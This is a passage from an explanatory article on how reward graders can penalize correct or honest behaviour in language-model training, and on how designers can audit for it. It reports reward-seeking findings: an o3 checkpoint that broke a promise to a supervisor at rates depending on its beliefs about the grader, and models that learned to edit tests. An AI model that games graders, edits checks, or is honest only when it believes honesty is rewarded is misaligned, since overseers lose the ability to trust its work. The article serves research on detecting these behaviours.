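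Even rare rating errors can create strong pressure to predict the raters' judgments rather than be honest. Suppose raters wrongly penalize honesty on 2% of tasks, so that predicting their judgments earns an extra 0.02 points per task on average. In the idealized formula for training with a KL penalty of weight β, the odds that the model predicts the raters' judgments grow by a factor of e^(0.02/β). If the model initially does this in 1% of its attempts, full optimization raises that share to 7% when β is 0.01, and to more than 99% when β is 0.002.

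Fixing the errors that people notice reduces the advantage of dishonesty but doesn't necessarily remove it. A model that can predict the raters' judgments may also predict which mistakes they will catch. Training would then discourage only the dishonesty that people can detect and still reward the rest.

The calculation leaves out simpler ways to gain the same reward. When Egashira and colleagues penalized a formatting bracket, their models stopped using it, which requires no understanding of graders. If the grader's errors follow a simple pattern, a narrow habit like this may be enough to earn the reward. Predicting the grader becomes more useful when its errors vary across many kinds of tasks and the model has enough information to recognize them.

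A model could also learn to pursue the grader's approval even if the rewards contain no errors. If a grader always rewards the intended behaviour, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one earn the same reward, so training does not favour either. Højmark and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to encourage reward-seeking because tracking the grader works across many environments. On Cotra's argument, penalizing honesty adds to this pressure because the reward-seeking model then scores higher.

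### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research measured reward-seeking by changing a model's beliefs about its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, news articles, academic papers and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, while users preferred explicit loops. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the first copy then wrote more comprehensions than the second, its behaviour followed the grader's preferences over the users'.

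Their main measure compares how often the two copies show the same behaviour:

gap = log-odds when the grader prefers it − log-odds when the other party prefers it.

Log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the share of responses with the behaviour. A positive gap means the model sides with the grader.

The comparison needs two parties with opposite preferences. If the documents described only one party, a model might assume that everyone shares that party's preference. In an early test, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured comprehensions. It inferred that the leadership would want to comply with the law, and began using comprehensions.

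Højmark and colleagues did not rely on stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because a model may recognize that as a test. Stating it there can still produce striking examples. In one from their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a user asked for a random odd number while stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

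To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified each model's target. It was less reliable on three other sets of tasks, where the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. They attribute this mainly to weak training of that model, which had favoured the grader to begin with.

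They also tested two models that had learned to edit the tests when Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, trained them on programming tasks. The average difference between the copies' use of comprehensions, in the direction the grader favoured, rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

### How a later checkpoint differed

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly than the earlier ones. The gaps changed comparatively little across checkpoints when the documents set users, leadership and EU law against each other, so the increase doesn't look like a general rise in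 responsiveness to authority.

The next experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could complete the task only with that tool. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded task completion and leadership that demanded honesty. The other copy's documents described a grader that rewarded honesty and leadership that demanded task completion. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise, and the last column is calculated from those shares.

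| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late checkpoint's behaviour depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a report.

The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it had seen any of the documents, so believing that the grader rewarded completion didn't make the model much more dishonest. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty had a large effect, even though the same documents described leadership as wanting the task completed. This suggests that a reward for honesty can strongly affect such a model, but its honesty may not last if it comes to believe that the grader has changed or is absent.

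Højmark and colleagues examined whether the later checkpoint was better at absorbing or recalling the documents, along with other explanations, and found none that adequately accounted for the results. The comparisons without a grader changed little, which also counts against better absorption or recall as the explanation. The gap grew clearly on short Python tasks and the promise task, but results were mixed on two other sets. All the evidence of growth comes from a single training run, tested mostly on short tasks.

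### What caused the change?

Højmark and colleagues did not vary how often o3's graders made mistakes, so they can't tell whether penalized honesty caused the increase or whether the model would have become as sensitive to a perfectly accurate grader. The experiment with Redwood's models comes closer to identifying a cause because it compared models before and after training that led to reward hacking. But the tests in that experiment erred by accepting bad work, not by rejecting good work.

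The study also doesn't show that o3 valued reward for its own sake. A comment on the Alignment Forum post *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* suggests that o3 had acquired a drive to solve the task in certain coding contexts, which probably wouldn't extend beyond them. The commenter sees evidence that models aren't pure reward optimizers but do partly pursue whatever training selects for. A drive to solve tasks could explain why the late checkpoint broke its promise so often at first, but it can't easily explain why the rate fell to 9% when only the checkpoint's beliefs about the grader and leadership had changed.

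The effect may not occur in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the study with Olmo 3, an open model with released checkpoints from before and after RLVR. The effect did not replicate. This weakens any claim that verifiable rewards generally make models reward-seeking, but it doesn't overturn the o3 result, which came from a different model and training run.

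A null result from this method is also hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe extensively before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the set-up is poor. Kimi K2.5 had learned to edit tests for reward, yet its measured preference for the grader rose by only 13 points, so a weaker tendency in Olmo 3 could be hard to detect.

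To test Cotra's argument directly, researchers could train copies of one model on the same tasks with different graders. One grader would be accurate, one would reject some honest or correct work at random, and one would consistently reward a dishonest alternative over honest or correct work. Researchers could then measure the grader gap in each copy. If the gap grew equally in all of them, penalized honesty could not be its main cause. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) introduces a framework for this kind of question, trait selection decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more common.

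## How can a designer find out that correct behaviour is being penalized?

A designer can first compare the rewards for correct behaviour and its alternatives on paper, then test the grader on answers known to be right, and then check a sample of real rejections. Once training starts, a few measurements can reveal faults that those checks missed. Every method needs a source of right answers other than the grader.

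### Calculating rewards on paper

If the reward is a formula, the designer can calculate the average reward for the intended behaviour and for the highest-scoring alternative before training. The first alternatives to check are those that take no skill, such as guessing, exaggerating and idling. The table gives both averages for three schemes described earlier.

| Scheme | Intended behaviour | Average reward | Rival | Average reward |
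|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point for a right answer, 0 otherwise, with a 10% chance of being right | Say "I don't know" | 0 | Guess | 0.10 |
| Penalty equal to the absolute error of a stated probability, with a belief of 0.7 | Report 0.7 | −0.42 | Report 1 | −0.30 |
| Four partners share output, and an hour's work adds 10 but costs the worker 6 | Work | −3.5 | Idle | 0 |

The rival earns more in every row, so each scheme penalizes the intended behaviour in expectation.

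In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) used this kind of comparison to test published reward functions for self-driving cars. They compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. Anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions they could evaluate gave the crash a higher total. This can happen when the reward for progress outweighs the penalty for crashing. For example, if a car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 3 points for a crash, crashing halfway through a 10-kilometre trip earns 5 − 3 = 2 points, while staying parked earns 0.

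A reward function can rank those two trips correctly and still accept far too much risk. To test for this, Knox and colleagues found the chance p of completing the trip at which driving and parking are equally good:

reward for parking = p × reward for completing the trip + (1 − p) × reward for crashing.

In the example, a penalty of 10 for a crash gives a p of one-third, which works out at one crash every 10 kilometres. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions would have accepted 2,000 times as many crashes as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver has. The figure for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, and one of the nine functions was meant for a racing game, but the gap is too large to depend on precise figures.

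A realistic crash penalty could teach an inexperienced agent never to drive, much as a heavy penalty for errors taught the puzzle model never to answer. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a light penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent's driving improves.

They also found that at least 13 of 19 publications rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, instead of the results of good driving. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. These faults may have lasted because designers judged the reward by the agents it produced. All eight teams that described their process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until an agent behaved acceptably. An agent that trains for longer, or with another algorithm, may then find the bad behaviour that would have earned a higher reward all along.

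Later work reduces such comparisons to a single number. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers designers an alignment metric, and *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses one that compares how two reward functions rank all trajectories (complete runs of behaviour). A good score doesn't rule out a mistake at the top of the ranking, where mistakes do the most harm because training moves the policy towards whatever ranks highest.

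If the reward comes from a trained model, the designer has no simple formula to work through but can estimate the same comparison from samples. *CriticHack* (2026) does this for robots with visual rewards. It collects one batch of runs from the initial policy and flags the reward if runs in which the robot handled the wrong object score higher, on average, than the runs they compete with. The check took 120 to 512 runs, compared with 5,040 to train a policy once. It can't cover behaviour that the initial policy never produces.

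### Running known-good answers through the grader

A calculation assumes that the grader works as intended. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends testing this by writing a reference solution for every task and confirming that it passes. If it fails, either the task or the grader is broken.

Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research. The grader had rejected 96.12 because the answer key had 96.124991…, and some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. After a researcher fixed these faults and gave the model less restrictive software to work in, it scored 95%. Anthropic also describes tasks from METR, an organization that tests AI models, that told agents to reach a certain score but passed them only if they exceeded it. As a result, models that followed the instruction did worse than models that ignored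 it. Testing the grader on a reference solution that reached exactly the stated score would have exposed this fault, but a solution that exceeded the score would have passed and left it hidden.

A single passing reference solution is therefore weak evidence that the tests accept correct solutions, especially if someone wrote the tests around it. The tests in the pylint task described earlier would pass the reference solution and fail one with a different function name. Several solutions by different people make a better test, but even if k independent solutions all pass, the true rejection rate for solutions of that sort could still be as high as about 3/k at 95% confidence, or 10% for 30 solutions.

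The designer also has to think of the solutions to test the grader with. On a flight-booking problem, Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the user better than the expected answer, but the grader marked it as a failure. Anthropic advises grading what an agent produced, not the steps it took. Including some wrong solutions also helps, because a grader that accepts everything would pass a test containing only correct ones.

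### Generating known-good answers by rewriting the key

A program can generate many correct answers by *metamorphic testing*, which means changing an input in a way whose effect on the correct output is already known. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) applies this to mathematics checkers. The program takes an answer from the answer key, rewrites it without changing its meaning (for example, by adding a full stop), and has the checker grade the result against the original. Because the two answers are equal by construction, every rejection is a proven checker error, and no person has to review it.

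Xin applied 43 kinds of rewrite to 4,990 answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checker configurations.

| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Rewrites that got a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Text comparison from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 100% |
| Text, then numbers, then algebra (SymPy) | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, set to read LaTeX | 79.9% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, set to read plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% |

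The SymPy checker accepted every rewrite it finished checking, and crashed or ran out of time on the rest. If the training code scores a crash as zero, the model loses the reward just as it would if the checker had rejected a correct answer, but the repair is different. For Math-Verify's LaTeX setting, 93.0% of the failures involved spaces or punctuation, such as a full stop or a line break after the answer, and these are easy to fix.

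Some rewrites were designed to change the meaning, so accepting any of them was a proven error. One checker, for example, accepts answers that are off by one when the correct answer is 10,000 or more, because it allows a relative error of 0.01% and so treats 10,001 as equal to 10,000.

These percentages don't measure how often a checker rejects a model's real answers, because models don't produce all the rewrites equally often. Huang and colleagues found that the Hugging Face checker, which comes from the same library as Math-Verify, accepted about 93% of correct mathematics answers from one model. The ranking of the checkers is also uncertain, because Xin tested each one only on the kinds of rewrite it is meant to handle, and 2,000 of the answers were artificial. Without those answers, the text comparison accepts 87.8% and the SymPy checker 88.3%, which swaps the top two.

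Metamorphic testing works best for finding faults to fix. It can't reveal a wrong answer key, because it relies on the key being correct. It also can't reveal that a valid form of answer is being penalized if none of its rewrites produce that form.

### Auditing a sample of rejections

To learn how many correct answers a grader rejects, someone has to check the model's own answers. Suppose a grader rejects 400 of 1,000 answers. An auditor checks a random sample of 200 rejected answers and finds that 20 were correct. That is 10% of the sample, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6.6% to 14.9%.

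If 10% of the 400 rejections are mistakes, the grader rejected 40 correct answers. If all 600 acceptances are right, there were 640 correct answers, so the false-negative rate is 40/640, or about 6%. The interval for that rate is about 4% to 9%.

The auditor should check some acceptances too. If 5% of all acceptances are wrong, the false-negative rate barely changes (40 of 610, or 6.6%), but the grader has accepted 30 of 390 wrong answers, or 7.7%, and Youden's J falls from 0.94 to 0.86.

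A small audit can rule out a badly broken grader, but not a modest error rate. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) used a separate checker for each theorem, written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. One of the researchers judged 101 accepted and 76 rejected answers and traced no mistake to a faulty checker. By the 3/k rule, faulty checkers could still account for up to about 4% of rejections.

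Samples can also contain less information than their size suggests, because errors cluster by question. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, examined 24,998 groups of eight answers from a small Qwen model. Grading errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53, although shared difficulty may explain part of it. At that correlation, eight answers to one question are worth only

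8 ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7

independent answers. If the 200 rejections came from 25 questions, eight from each, they would count as about 42, and the interval would widen to between 4% and 23%. Auditors should therefore spread their sample over as many questions as possible.

### Why hard questions need their own sample

The rate on hard questions can be much higher than the overall rate. The table splits the same 1,000 answers into easy and hard questions, consistent with the totals above.

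| Questions | Answers | Correct | Correct but rejected | All rejections | Share of rejections that are mistakes | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 600 | 570 | 10 | 40 | 25% | 1.8% |
| Hard | 400 | 70 | 30 | 360 | 8% | 43% |
| All | 1,000 | 640 | 40 | 400 | 10% | 6.3% |

The grader rejects nearly half of the correct answers to hard questions. A designer who looked only at the share of rejections that are mistakes would think the easy questions were the problem. The model also has the most to learn from the hard questions. If only one of its eight attempts at a question is right and the grader rejects it, the model learns nothing from those attempts.

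When Zhou and colleagues examined why judges rejected correct answers, they dealt with this by drawing 5,000 correct answers from each level of difficulty. Their main findings also held when they estimated difficulty without an answer key, so a designer can sort questions by difficulty before anyone has checked the answers.

Comparing two graders can show which tasks to check for grading errors. Before training, Zhang had a model write 16 programs for each task and counted those that passed the original tests but failed a larger set. Tasks with higher counts tended to be those where failing programs later earned more reward (a rank correlation of 0.80). To look for wrongful rejections instead, a designer would count answers that the training grader rejects but a second grader accepts. If auditors then sample these disagreements more heavily, they must reweight the results to match the true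 proportions.

### Warning signs during training

The most direct way to find out during training is to measure the true reward alongside the training reward. Egashira and colleagues computed both at every step, along with the grader's error rates, from the 256 answers the model had already generated for training. They could do this because a program can always solve the sums they used. For other tasks, a designer can set aside questions with carefully checked answers and have a slower, better grader score the responses.

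Matching rewards don't prove that the grader is accurate. If a grader accepts a share *a* of right answers and *b* of wrong ones, and a share *c* of answers are right, then

training reward − true reward = b(1 − c) − (1 − a)c.

If half the answers are right and the grader accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, the average reward is 0.5, the same as with a perfect grader, although one verdict in five is wrong. The designer should therefore record separately how often the grader rejects right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones.

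A length penalty or a pooled payoff can penalize correct work even when the grader is perfect. The designer can check for this by recording the advantage of each response known to be correct. With a plain right-or-wrong reward and a sound grader, none of these advantages should be negative. If some are negative, but correct responses still have a higher average advantage than wrong responses to the same question, the scheme penalizes correct work only in some instances. If correct responses have the lower average, the scheme penalizes correct work in expectation on that question.

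A designer can also regrade stored responses with a different checker, recompute the advantages and count how many change sign. When Xin did this with four rule-based checkers, any two of them disagreed about the sign of at least one advantage in at most 0.83% of groups. But similar checkers can make the same mistakes. On 5,556 human-labelled answers, the strictest of the four matched the human label only 75.9% of the time, although the sample was chosen to include many answers on which the checkers disagreed.

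A designer can also check the tasks that the model always fails. According to Anthropic, when a frontier model fails a task in all of 100 attempts, the task is usually broken. A model that could solve it 5% of the time would have only a 0.6% chance of failing every attempt. But if the model could solve it 1% of the time, that chance would be 37%, so for a weaker model the task may simply be hard. In its review of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI used its own software to search the attempts and their failure records for signs of a faulty test.

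A sudden change in format or language, as when Qwen began answering in Chinese, suggests that the model has found a kind of answer the training grader scores differently. Checking the answers with a trusted grader can show which error the training grader is making. If answers in the old format were just as correct but earned less, it was wrongly rejecting them. If answers in the new format are wrong but earn rewards, it is wrongly accepting them.

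A drop in abstention is harder to interpret, because a model that learns more should answer more questions. The designer can include some questions that lack necessary information, so that "I don't know" remains the right response. If the model abstains less often on those questions, it is learning to guess. Anthropic recommends testing both where a behaviour should occur and where it shouldn't. It bases this on its experience with web search, where testing only whether a model searches when it should can produce a model that searches for almost everything.

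Some faults are easier to see in the text than in the statistics. When the model kept deriving 24 but writing 48, anyone who read its output could easily see that the label was wrong. Anthropic's staff regularly read transcripts to check whether a failed attempt contained a real mistake or the grader had rejected a valid solution.

### Measuring again and reporting the results

A designer needs to repeat these measurements because a grader's error rates can change as the policy adapts to the grader's systematic errors and solves harder questions. The errors may also cluster differently. In Xin's partial results for a larger Qwen model, the correlation within groups was 0.66 instead of 0.53, which would make the same audit less precise.

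Gupta and Joshi found that almost all published error rates were measured on fixed collections of answers, not on the answers a policy produces during training. Their survey proposes that researchers report the following.

| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Verifier | Its name, version and settings, how it extracts answers, how often it returns a verdict, how finely it judges, any limit on its output, and which grader produced the final test scores |
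| Verifier errors | False-positive and false-negative rates, or J with an interval, on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training; whether errors are random or systematic; attempts to fool model-based verifiers; the rate of invalid responses |
| Training | True reward beside training reward; the final and best checkpoints; success with one attempt and with several; variation between runs |
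| Evaluation | More than one model family; comparisons with random and format-only rewards; benchmarks newer than the model, with a test for contamination; results by problem and category |
| Training without an answer key | How often the rewards are right, as well as how often the labels are |
| Data | Checked reference answers; the verdicts and code; for training data copied from another model, selection by true reward |

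They also advise against treating the variety of a model's outputs (its entropy) as a sign that training is healthy.

The list was written for verifiers, so it omits two useful measurements: the advantage of responses known to be correct, and abstention on unanswerable questions. Reward accuracy can also be misleading when there is no answer key, as it was in the TTRL experiment, so researchers should report J separately for questions with wrong labels.

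Current practice is far from this standard. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, notes that benchmarks report a policy's success rate far more often than the error rate of the check used to judge success. Of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied most closely, only one fully described its reward function, how it discounted later rewards, when a trip ended and how long each time step lasted.

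### When the auditor makes the same mistakes

An audit can't reveal an error that the auditor shares with the grader. Suppose the auditor of the 1,000 answers recognizes only half of the correct answers that the grader rejected. The audit then finds 40 wrongly rejected answers when there are really 80, and the estimated false-negative rate is 6% when the true rate is 12%. The confidence interval doesn't account for this error, because it includes only the uncertainty from sampling.

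Adding auditors helps only if they make different mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier models acting as judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. In an exploratory test, Zhang found that two frontier models were poor at judging their own wrong programs that had passed the tests.

A designer can measure how often the auditor misses a wrongly rejected answer by adding rejected answers that are known to be correct, without telling the auditor which they are. If the auditor recognizes 45 out of 50, the designer can correct the estimate by dividing the number of wrongly rejected answers found among the rest by 0.9, provided that the added answers are about as hard to judge. If nobody can answer the questions reliably, there are no known-correct answers to add, and the designer needs evidence that the grader didn't have, such as a formal proof,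 a longer investigation or the eventual outcome.
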